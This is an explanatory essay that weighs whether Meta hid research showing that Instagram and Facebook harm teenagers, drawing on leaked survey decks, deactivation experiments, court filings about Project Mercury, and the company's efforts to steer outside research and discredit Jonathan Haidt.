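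Facebook wrote in its notes that the survey's sample was not representative, that the survey could not measure cause and effect, and that some of the differences between "better" and "worse" did not appear to be statistically significant. These limits apply equally to the 11 issues and the twelfth. Yet Raychoudhury wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens". She also wrote that American teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say that Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse, though the ratio of the numbers she gave, 346 and 137, is about 2.5.

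The researchers also found signs that a minority fared worse. One slide in the Deep Dive, titled "Teens who struggle with mental health say Instagram makes it worse", reported that teenagers dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to think the app was bad for them. Facebook replied in its notes that unhappy teenagers may see everything more negatively. The survey gave this some support, since those teenagers were also less positive about other parts of their lives.

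### What the company said in public

Facebook had both decks by early 2020. That January it invited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to its headquarters, where Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and his staff briefed him on their work against bullying and social pressure. Haidt found these efforts sincere, but told Wells and colleagues that nobody had suggested to him that the company had internal research showing a problem. In March 2020 researchers reported in a presentation on the company's message board that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. According to documents the Journal's reporters saw, top executives reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

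In March 2021 members of Congress asked Zuckerberg about children and mental health. He said the research "we've seen" showed that using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental-health ...". Asked whether the company had studied its effects on children, he said, "I believe the answer is yes." According to CBS News, he also said he did not believe his platform harmed children. His staff had reported the findings from the ten-country survey in February.

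In May 2021 Mosseri told reporters that research he had seen suggested Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". That claim is easier to defend, because several outside studies had found small average effects. In a later interview with the Journal, Mosseri said that some of the problems weren't necessarily widespread but that "their impact on people may be huge". His May remark, as the Journal quoted it, did not include that qualification.

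Also in May, Instagram began letting users hide the number of "likes" on posts. The change came out of Project Daisy, an experiment that hid like counts for six weeks in late 2019 and covered 12% of Instagram's users. Revenue fell by about 1%. People who had the feature cared less about likes, and negative comparison with others fell by about 2%, but staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". According to Wells and colleagues, senior executives still argued to him that launching it would make the company look good. When it launched, Mosseri admitted publicly that it hadn't much changed how people felt, and he could have been equally candid about the problem it was meant to solve.

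In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to release the internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent a six-page reply that included none of its studies. It said it knew of no consensus among experts about how much screen time is too much. It also said its research was proprietary and "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally". Blumenthal called the answers evasive.

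The company's tone changed after the Journal's article appeared on September 14. That day, Instagram's head of public policy wrote in *Using research to improve your experience*, "We stand by this research" (Newton, 2021). She acknowledged that some people, especially those already feeling down, had said that Instagram might make things worse. Mosseri told the Journal that he was "very proud" of the work. Twelve days after the article, Raychoudhury stressed that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers, and by the end of the month Facebook was criticising its own employees' wording slide by slide. Many of the criticisms were correct, but the company made them in public only when it needed to defend itself.

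Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, played down the research before a Senate subcommittee on September 30. She said that eight in ten teenagers had a positive or neutral experience. That figure seems to come from the Deep Dive survey, because Raychoudhury had given much the same figure for American teenagers in that study a few days earlier. In the title of their slide, the researchers had instead reported that a fifth of teenagers said the app made them feel worse about themselves, and that British girls were the most negative. Both versions are accurate, but Davis chose the one more favorable to Facebook.

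### How the documents measure up to the four tests

The clearest failing in this record is that Facebook withheld evidence. It refused two senators' request for its studies and released the two decks only after a leak. Raychoudhury denied that the company had hidden anything and said it had talked publicly about the good and bad sides of social media for more than a decade. Facebook had published some research on how users compare themselves with others. Its reason for secrecy also has some merit, since employees may write less frankly if they expect their slides to end up in a newspaper. Even so, it could have given the senators a summary of the results, and Mosseri said it should find a way to share overviews. Nothing in the two decks or the correspondence suggests that anyone at Facebook destroyed documents, as some Philip Morris executives did.

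The public statements only partly meet their test. In the remarks quoted from the March hearing, Zuckerberg told Congress about the benefits but left out the girls who had told his researchers that they felt worse. Deliberate half-truths counted as fraud in the tobacco case, but these documents don't show whether his omission was deliberate. His statement was also milder than the cigarette makers' flat denials, and he confirmed that the company had studied the subject.

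Senior people at Facebook had access to findings that many girls said Instagram made them feel worse. It is much harder to show that they knew the girls were right. According to Haidt, Zuckerberg told him that he thought the research literature was contradictory and didn't clearly point to harm. A remark to an outside critic is weaker evidence of what he believed than a private message to a colleague would be, but many independent scientists held the same opinion. Two of Facebook's researchers also told the Journal that some of their samples were small and that it was unclear whether Instagram had caused some of the effects they had found. By contrast, William Farone found no such doubts among the scientists at Philip Morris.

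The remaining test is serious harm, which these documents cannot establish on their own. Suicidal thoughts and eating disorders are serious, but the two decks record what teenagers believed caused them. Candice Odgers, one of the sceptical psychologists, told NPR that most teenagers, if asked, say social media harms them, but that studies using objective measures find very little connection. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher on young people and media, called the tobacco comparison "a useless distraction", partly because the evidence against cigarettes was so much stronger.

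Judging by the 2021 documents alone, Facebook withheld research that the public had good reason to want and gave a one-sided account of its findings. The documents do not prove concealment like the tobacco companies', because surveys like these could not establish that Instagram was causing serious harm. Facebook knew how to run a stronger kind of study, because in Project Daisy it had changed the product for some users and compared them with the rest.

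## Whether Instagram and Facebook harm teenagers

Facebook can only have concealed a serious harm if its apps cause one. Its leaked surveys could not show that they do, so the evidence has to come from published research. Much of that research shows that young people who use social media heavily are, on average, slightly more depressed and anxious than those who don't, but scientists disagree about whether the apps are the reason.

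### Why surveys and correlations are not enough

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed several years of this research. Its report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), explains why most of the studies cannot show whether social media harms teenagers. Instagram may make a teenager unhappy, but an unhappy teenager may also spend more time on Instagram, and something else may cause both the unhappiness and the extra time online.

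Even when researchers follow the same teenagers over several years, they can struggle to tell whether social media caused their depression. The committee gives the example of a teenager who turns to social media for distraction after learning that her parents are divorcing. If the divorce makes her depressed months later, her heavy social media use will have come before the depression without causing it.

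The newest large study of this kind followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, while anxiety showed no such cycle (Dolan 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). If so, a simple correlation combines the effect of use on depression with the effect of depression on use, and can't show how large either one is.

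There are also very few teenagers left who don't use social media. The National Academies compare this to studying lung cancer in a population where everyone smokes. Smoking could not explain why only some people got the disease, even if it caused most of the cases.

A deactivation study avoids some of these problems. Researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a few weeks and compare them with users who stay. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar in other ways, such as how many have divorcing parents. If the people who left then feel better than those who stayed, leaving is probably the reason.

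### What happened when people left

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019; published in the American Economic Review in 2020). Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they found Facebook users who would give up the service for four weeks for less than $102, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do it. The comparison covered 1,637 people.

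Leaving freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. Their well-being, on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

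In survey data from the same people, the correlation between Facebook use and low well-being implied an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the effect measured in the experiment. This is a good reason to distrust large effects that come only from surveys.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of the participants $150 to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest, who served as the comparison group, got $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better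 than the comparison group, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better.

The Instagram result is the less certain of the two. Its p-value rose from a significant 0.016 to 0.14 after a correction for the 61 outcomes in the wider study, most of them political. Bak-Coleman and colleagues objected to the same correction in the voting results, though the study's researchers had committed to it in advance. Someone who only wants to know whether Instagram affects mood could still reasonably prefer the uncorrected figure.

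Meta was a partner in the study, inviting the users, switching off their accounts and supplying data on their activity. Eight of the 27 authors gave Meta as their affiliation. The academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The findings were also mildly unflattering to Meta, so the company is unlikely to have arranged them. Meta never published its own deactivation study, Project Mercury.

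The bigger limitation for teenagers is that everyone in the 2020 experiment was at least 18. The group closest in age to teenagers was women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of users. The researchers had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory. But critics had worried about Instagram's effect on young women for years, so the finding is more credible than one in an unexpected group.

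Participants who left Instagram also shifted all the time they saved to other apps, so the experiment mainly compares Instagram with those apps. It can't show what would happen to a teenager who spent that time outdoors or asleep.

### How much a small effect matters

These figures mean little without something to compare them with. Allcott and colleagues supply several benchmarks, though the measures of mood differ somewhat from row to row:

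| Change | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks, all users | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks, all users | 0.060 |
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 | 0.09 |
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 |
| Worsening of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 |

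An average person would barely notice an effect of this size. Someone at the 50th percentile would move to about the 52nd after leaving either platform. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

A small shift can still matter for people who are already doing badly. If mood follows a bell curve and everyone improves by 0.041 standard deviations, the share of people scoring as low as the worst-off tenth do now would fall from 10% to about 9.3%, or 7,000 fewer people in every million. With the larger effect for young women, it would fall to about 8.2%. Nobody has measured these drops, but the arithmetic shows how an effect too small for most users to feel could still concern a health ministry.

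The average could also hide a small, badly affected group. If leaving Instagram did nothing for 95 out of 100 people, the other five would each have to improve by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce that average. That is three times the average effect of a psychological intervention.

Nobody has found a small, badly affected group in these data. In the 2018 experiment, people who were less happy to begin with, and those who saw less of other people offline, gained more from leaving Facebook. But in the 2020 experiment, which had about twenty times as many participants, the unhappier half did not gain detectably more than the happier half. Comparing halves is too coarse to rule out a badly affected five per cent.

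### Newer trials, and the few with teenagers

Laura Lemahieu of the University of Antwerp has since led a meta-analysis, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), that pooled the results of many smaller trials of giving up social media entirely. Her team concluded that a break has little effect on well-being either way, according to Brown (2025) in Reason magazine.

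Other reviews have found larger benefits from cutting back on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 people and estimated that cutting back or stopping reduced depression by about 0.25 standard deviations, after adjusting for disappointing results that go unpublished. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 studies and found a modest average gain in well-being. The largest of these reviews, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), covers 35 studies and 7,160 people. It estimated improvements of 0.22 standard deviations in depression, 0.19 in anxiety and 0.36 in well-being, though results varied widely between studies.

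Those effects are several times larger than the ones from 2020. The 2020 experiment had more than four times as many participants as the 2026 review's 35 studies combined, so the review cannot have included it. Results vary more in small trials, and researchers may be less keen to publish those that show little effect. Many of the smaller trials also restricted social media in general, whereas people who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment could switch to TikTok. Both explanations probably account for part of the difference.

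Four recent experiments at Carleton University in Canada asked young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day and found no benefit. The researchers had registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis later. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most participants exceeded their limits. In the first three experiments, they started at nearly three hours a day and cut only about 12 to 29 minutes. This is fairly good evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about the effects of actually cutting back.

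Young people who are already struggling may gain more from cutting back on social media. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports that result from a randomised trial with 220 emotionally distressed young people. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a newer study with a similar result. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% after a one-week break. That was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

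Very few of these trials involved anyone under 18. One that did, *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence*, had 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18. Two groups gave up smartphones and social media for 21 days, one of them with a basic phone, and a third carried on as usual. Sleep, depressive symptoms and stress appeared to improve, but the improvements had gone two months later. The trial was meant mainly to find out whether teenagers would tolerate the restrictions, and each group that gave up smartphones had fewer than 30 pupils.

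The British government also commissioned interviews with 309 teenagers and their parents about a month of social media restrictions in May 2026. In Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), many teenagers reported better sleep and calmer moods, but many also felt cut off from friends who were still online. Participants could partly choose their restriction, so the results can't show cause and effect, as the researchers point out.

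A much better test has begun in Bradford, in the north of England. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 and randomly assign whole school year groups. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to one hour of social media a day, with none between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. Amy Orben, the psychologist who called the effects of screen time tiny, is one of the trial's leaders. The trial should finish in May 2027.

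### Haidt, Odgers and the National Academies

Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2023 essay that social media is a major cause of the epidemic of mental illness among teenage girls. He points out that depression among girls rose sharply in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones and Instagram were spreading, and that the heaviest users are the most depressed. He also argues that social media harms whole groups. Once everyone's social life has moved online, a girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, so she may gain little even if all of them would be better off without the apps.

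Candice Odgers replied that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She argues that when studies do find a link over time, it is often because teenagers who are already troubled use the apps more or differently. She also worries that blaming phones will distract people from other causes of distress, such as violence, discrimination and economic hardship. Mike Masnick makes a similar case more combatively in Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026).

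The National Academies committee came closer to Odgers's view. Charitable foundations, not technology companies, paid for its review. The committee concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. It said only that the evidence was too weak to show an effect, but Meta treats this as a finding of no effect. The National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) calls social media use "a constantly shifting calculus of the risky, the beneficial, and the mundane", which affects people differently.

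The experiments since then don't fully support either position. They weaken Odgers' argument about reverse causation, because people were assigned at random to leave the platforms and those who left still felt slightly better. But the effects are small compared with the decline Haidt wants to explain. For people aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large as the worsening of distress between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline, since one person spending five extra weeks off Instagram is very different from everybody having it for fifteen years.

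### What a short break can miss, and what it can exaggerate

That warning is the main objection to all deactivation studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect depression and similar harms to build up over years of use, and see no reason a few weeks away should undo them. They also compare a person who quits social media on her own to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Her friends still compare themselves with what they see online and arrange their weekends there. If Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right, the experiments understate the harm, possibly by a lot.

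The evidence is mixed on whether longer restrictions help more. In the 2018 trial, participants reported their mood by text message throughout the four weeks, and the benefit showed no sign of growing. But the largest meta-analysis found that longer restrictions were associated with bigger improvements in depression. None of these trials lasted long enough to measure effects over years.

There is better evidence on whole groups of friends. Facebook opened to entire American campuses, one after another, in 2004 and 2005, so economists could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges still waiting. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which is close in size to the effect of one person leaving in 2018. The National Academies called this compelling evidence that the platform could do harm. A group harm many times larger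 than the individual harm should have shown up here, but Facebook was then much smaller and had no news feed, and the students were not children.

Sceptics reply that the trials may exaggerate the harm because participants can't be given a placebo. They know they have left Instagram, many have heard that social media is bad for them, and people who expect to feel better often report feeling better. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, adds that researchers have expectations too, and that an influential early study was not preregistered, which left the researchers free to find what they hoped for.

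The 2020 experiment dealt with part of this problem. Everyone in it was paid to leave the platform for at least a week, so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving. But one group stayed away much longer, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that expectations affected the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that people in the industry have published research that partly blames social media's bad effects on users' negative beliefs about it. That explanation is convenient for the companies, but it could still be partly true.

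One bias makes the measured effect too small and the other makes it too large, and nobody knows how big either is. The Bradford trial should help with the first because it restricts most of a pupil's classmates at the same time, but it won't help much with the second because pupils will know which group they are in.

### Harms that an average cannot show

Some harms to teenagers do not depend on this dispute. We don't need a randomised trial to know that a 13-year-old is harmed when an adult sends her sexual messages or threatens to publish a picture of her. It is still uncertain how often this happens, and how many of those adults would have found a child somewhere else. The National Academies doubted that there was an effect on the whole population, but still called for new protections against online harassment.

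Deactivation studies would miss such cases almost entirely, because they average participants' reports of how they have felt lately, and most participants are adults. They would miss severe eating disorders for the same reasons. The National Academies cite an estimate that 0.9% of women and girls have anorexia at some point in their lives. If an app raised that figure by half, fewer than one additional girl in 200 would develop anorexia, which would be a grave harm but would barely change an average.

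This difference matters a lot for the question of concealment. An executive can honestly doubt that Instagram causes depression, since respected scientists doubt it, but would find it much harder to doubt that sexual approaches hurt children. A company that has read reports of such approaches therefore knows about a serious harm.

### How the evidence compares with smoking

The case against cigarettes also came largely from observation, since nobody randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Critics of Meta can therefore fairly say that it is wrong to demand a perfect experiment before believing in a harm.

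But the observational evidence on smoking was far stronger. Long-term smokers are more than ten times as likely to get lung cancer as people who have never smoked, and it is hard to imagine a hidden third factor strong enough to explain that. If leaving Instagram reduces the share of people in very low spirits from 10% to 9.3%, staying on it raises the risk of very low spirits by about 8%. A modest bias in how people answer a questionnaire could produce a difference of that size.

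Depression can easily make someone spend longer on a phone, but cancer can't cause smoking that began decades earlier. Smoking researchers also had plenty of non-smokers for comparison and could count tumours and deaths, while social media researchers have few non-users and rely mostly on people's reports of their own moods.

The published evidence on mood makes it likely that Instagram and Facebook slightly harm the average young adult, and plausible that they seriously harm some teenagers. This evidence is far weaker than what the Surgeon General reported about cigarettes in 1964. From that year on, a tobacco executive who denied the danger was contradicting public science. Meta's executives could not have found an equally clear answer in public research, so what the company's own experiments found, and what it did with the findings, matters more.

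## How Meta handled research that could show harm

Project Mercury, which Facebook (now Meta) ran in 2020, is the most important of the company's own experiments. Company scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out how deactivating Facebook affects people. Academics had already published a similar study, but this time the company was testing its own product and could decide alone whether anyone else would see the result.

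### Project Mercury

The design was simple. TechSpot describes a survey-based experiment in which selected users left Facebook for a week. According to internal documents that lawyers later quoted in court, those who left reported "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". (Social comparison means measuring oneself against other people.)

The quotations come from a brief filed in November 2025, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Six school districts, including Tucson in Arizona and Harford County in Maryland, were suing Meta and other social media companies. The companies had asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to rule for them without a trial. The districts' lawyers wanted to persuade her that a jury should hear the evidence, so they had good reason to choose the most damaging sentences. Meta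 objected to making the underlying documents public, though its spokesman Andy Stone said it was only resisting an over-broad request. Stone called the quotations cherry-picked, which is a complaint about context and not a denial that employees wrote them.

According to the brief, Meta did not publish the result. It called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. At least one researcher disagreed, writing, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Insurance Journal reports that another employee feared that by staying silent Meta would be acting like the cigarette makers, "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

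That last remark is probably the most damaging sentence in the dispute. It shows that someone inside Meta saw the likeness to tobacco and feared the company would stay silent, but it doesn't show that the harm was nearly as serious as that of smoking, or that senior executives agreed. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried an early version of the news report in which staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then in charge of Facebook's public affairs, that the findings were valid. The later version mentions only an unnamed employee who insisted that they were. If the early version is right, a top executive heard directly from staff that the study was sound, which would matter a lot for the test of knowledge. The two versions also differ on whether the project covered Instagram as well as Facebook.

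Stone says Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, which is a reasonable scientific objection. After years of bad press about Facebook, some participants may have felt better simply because they expected to, as sceptics say of the published trials.

But a flawed method is a reason to run a better study, and in the autumn of 2020 Meta was a partner in one, the much larger election experiment, whose design reduced that problem. Its cooperation in research on the same question partly helps its case. But Meta had given up the power to block publication of the election experiment, while it kept that power over Mercury and dropped the project after seeing the results.

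The public may not have lost much when Meta withheld Mercury's results. The sentence the lawyers quoted doesn't give the size of any of the improvements, and academics had already reported that people who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 felt a little better. Stanford Magazine wrote that their mood "improved only slightly", and that this called into question the idea that social media makes people feel bad about themselves. That made the finding seem almost reassuring, although a similar one looks incriminating when it comes from inside Meta. If Mercury's effect was about as small, Meta withheld confirmation of something scientists already knew. The cigarette makers' private knowledge about low-tar cigarettes would have been much more valuable to the public.

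Meta's statement to Congress may be a bigger problem than the unpublished study. The districts' lawyers allege that the company said it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project says in *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025) that Meta gave this answer to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and calls it a deliberate lie.

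The quotations so far don't show whether the answer was a lie. The person who drafted it may not have known about Mercury. The quoted result is also about "people", not teenage girls specifically, and a careful lawyer could argue that a week-long survey of Facebook users doesn't quantify harm to girls. Still, "no ability" is a strange claim from a company that could switch off accounts and survey whom it liked, and that had already measured in Project Daisy how a change to Instagram affected well-being. At best the answer looks like a half-truth, whether or not the speaker meant to mislead anyone.

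### Children in virtual reality

In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents about children's safety on the company's apps and virtual reality headsets. They accused Meta of deleting and editing evidence of harm that its researchers had gathered. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets, because it might cause trouble with regulators. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, leaked documents show that staff had worried since 2017 about children who lied about their age to use virtual reality products meant for older people.

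Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. US law partly supports this. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company generally needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A researcher who records a young child by accident may therefore have to destroy the recording.

Privacy can't justify everything the employees describe, though. A researcher can delete a child's name and voice and still write down that a child was there and what happened to her. If Meta removed the finding along with the personal details, privacy was not the whole reason. The same law gives companies a motive not to look for young children. A company whose service is aimed at the general public takes on most of its duties under the act only once it actually knows that a particular user is under 13, so a study that finds young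 children on the service can create new legal obligations.

This evidence is stronger than an outsider's complaint because the accusers worked at Meta and brought documents, but it is weaker than a court finding. If the account of the deletions is accurate, the deletions are the closest parallel in Meta's record to Philip Morris's destruction of documents, although the Philip Morris executives were also violating a court order.

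### Lawyers and secrecy

In the US, attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret when their purpose is to get legal advice. The rule exists so that people can tell their lawyers the truth. But copying a lawyer into an ordinary business message doesn't turn it into legal advice. If it did, a company could withhold any awkward email from the other side in a lawsuit.

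O'Connor (2026) writes in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that Meta tried this. She says the company included its attorneys in risky internal correspondence so that attorney-client privilege would cover it, and that the judge did not accept the claim. More of the company's papers then became public in October 2026. Cailin O'Connor is a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, and co-wrote both papers with Bak-Coleman on industry influence, so she already had a firm opinion of Meta when she read these documents.

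When a claim of privilege fails, the other side may read the papers, but that doesn't mean the lawyers gave improper advice. An essay in After Babel, Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, goes much further and accuses Meta's attorneys of "following Big Tobacco's playbook" and aiding the company's disregard for children's safety. The essay relies on Project Mercury, but the passages quoted from the Mercury documents describe what scientists and managers did with a study and don't mention lawyers. The October papers contain better evidence about the lawyers.

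### The plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt

Most coverage of those papers was about Haidt. In 2023, the year he published his essay blaming social media for girls' mental illness, Meta employees discussed how to turn other academics against him. They called this a "whisper strategy", according to Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* quotes an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him.

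Notes of the meeting are in the public court file, so readers don't have to rely on the plaintiffs' lawyers for what was said. In them Curtiss Cobb, a Meta vice president, appears to ask how to make academics disavow Haidt and adds, "Can’t co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, points out that the people in the meeting were members of a research team and not Meta's top leadership, which is a fair correction to some of the headlines. But Cobb was then vice president of research for monetization and public affairs, among other things, and was senior enough to influence which studies Meta ran. He also has a doctorate in sociology from Stanford and knew how academics think.

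The notes are strong evidence that the discussion took place, but weak evidence that anybody acted on it. People suggest things in brainstorming meetings that they never do, and shorthand notes can make a half-serious remark look like a plan.

*Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that one participant hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece". This was presumably Andrew Gelman, a well-known statistician at Columbia University who often criticises weak research. Gelman says that nobody at Facebook or Meta has contacted him about Haidt or his work. He called the revelation "absolutely horrible".

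Candice Odgers, who wrote the hostile review of Haidt's book, also defended herself after an article in the London Times that she took to suggest Meta had paid her and others to criticise Haidt. She replied that Meta had never approached her to shape what she says in public, and that her views rest on years of her own research. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes, and observes that the Times did not claim that Meta had paid her. The article only made her look suspicious by putting her criticism next to the notes.

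boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, writes that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan. danah boyd (she spells her name without capitals) has studied teenagers online since graduate school, and has worked for technology companies but never for Meta, which she calls "unethical to the core". She also says that representatives of the National Academies told her she couldn't talk to their committee members, because Haidt had described her to them as a corporate shill. This is her account alone. If it is right, accusations of industry influence have kept at least one critic of Haidt away from an official review, whether or not she was under any influence.

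These denials can't prove that Meta approached nobody, but given them, the notes are no reason to discount what Odgers or Gelman has written. A plan to recruit critics would be some evidence of Meta's intentions, but it wouldn't help settle whether Haidt is right.

### Studies that lawyers would not approve

A less famous part of the October papers is more relevant to whether Meta suppressed research. O'Connor describes researchers at Meta frustrated that the company's lawyers kept stopping them from studying young people's mental health. One asked, "if the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?"

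The researcher may have been being sarcastic, but the question makes sense only if people on the team thought the lawyers were judging studies by what they might find. A lawyer worried about privacy would ask who the participants were and whether their parents had agreed. Whether the questionnaire asked about loneliness or friendship would matter little, although questions about self-harm do need extra safeguards, such as a plan for helping a child who says she is in danger.

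Meta says it does approve research on young people. Both accounts could be true, since a company can approve many studies and still refuse the ones most likely to embarrass it. Settling the question would require a list of every study Meta's researchers proposed, with the lawyers' decision on each and the reason for it. The plaintiffs are still seeking thousands more documents, which may include such a list.

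A study that a company never runs is harder to detect than one it hides. Mercury produced results that employees argued about, but when a lawyer rejects a proposed study, the only evidence left is the proposal. The tobacco comparison would call this withholding evidence, though Meta would have deliberately avoided gathering that evidence and could truthfully say it knew of no harm.

### Plans for a National Academies study

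Meta also hoped to influence research outside the company. According to O'Connor, employees planned to work with the National Academies on an assessment of social media and young people's mental health. They wanted to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, they would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". The families and states suing Meta blame the harm on product features, such as endless feeds.

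Companies often suggest topics to scientific bodies, and wanting credit for it is fine. Meta's plan to leave its product's own features out of the research is much harder to defend, because it would have kept the researchers from studying the most likely causes of harm that Meta could fix.

Nothing in O'Connor's account establishes that the study Meta had in mind was the National Academies' 2024 report, which concluded that the research did not show an effect on adolescents' health across the population. Meta now refers parents to the report and points out on its website that the report "devotes an entire chapter" to the possible benefits of social media, but several facts suggest that Meta did not control it. Charitable foundations paid for it. The committee heard from Haidt and from Jean Twenge, another psychologist who blames phones and social media for teenagers' unhappiness, according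 to the agenda in an appendix to the report. The committee also discussed product features, describing how algorithms favour posts like those a user has responded to before and warning that the resulting feedback loops can make harmful content worse.

So if Meta did try to keep features out of that report, it failed. The attempt could still have affected smaller things, such as which questions came first, and someone who had only the finished report couldn't tell whether it had.

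Like Meta, TikTok courted respected outside organisations. It sponsored the National PTA, a parents' and teachers' association, and the districts' lawyers quote TikTok staff boasting that the association would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall".

### How many scientists have ties to the companies

A company that wants friendly research doesn't have to ask for it if many of the scientists already depend on the company for money or data. In January 2026 Bak-Coleman and colleagues tried to count how many do. They collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, written by 1,210 authors. For each author, they searched public records for three kinds of tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X: having worked for the company, received money from it, or collaborated with its employees.

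They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journal's rules on competing interests, which cover the previous three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. They call these ties "disclosable" and count an article as having one if at least one of its authors does.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
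| A formal declaration of competing interests | 13% |
| A tie that readers could find anywhere in the article | 20% |
| A disclosable tie of any author | 49% |
| A disclosable tie of an author or the academic editor | 66% |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the most troubling result. It means that roughly 85 articles had a tie that they did not disclose. Of the 227 articles with a declaration of no competing interests, 42% had disclosable ties.

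Peer reviewers usually stay anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of those had recent industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that around 80% of the articles had a link to industry through an author, editor or reviewer, assuming that anonymous reviewers are similar and that each article had at least two of them. This is their least reliable figure, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

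The ties are concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of authors had one, but nearly everyone with six or more articles in these journals did. The most active tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Some of this may be innocent, because only the companies can supply certain data, and prestigious journals favor articles based on data that nobody else has.

The definition of a tie is also fairly loose. Money from Google counts even if the study is about Instagram, and a past collaboration with one Microsoft employee can be enough to put an article with twenty authors in the "tied" half. But the researchers must have missed a lot of ties, because when they compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

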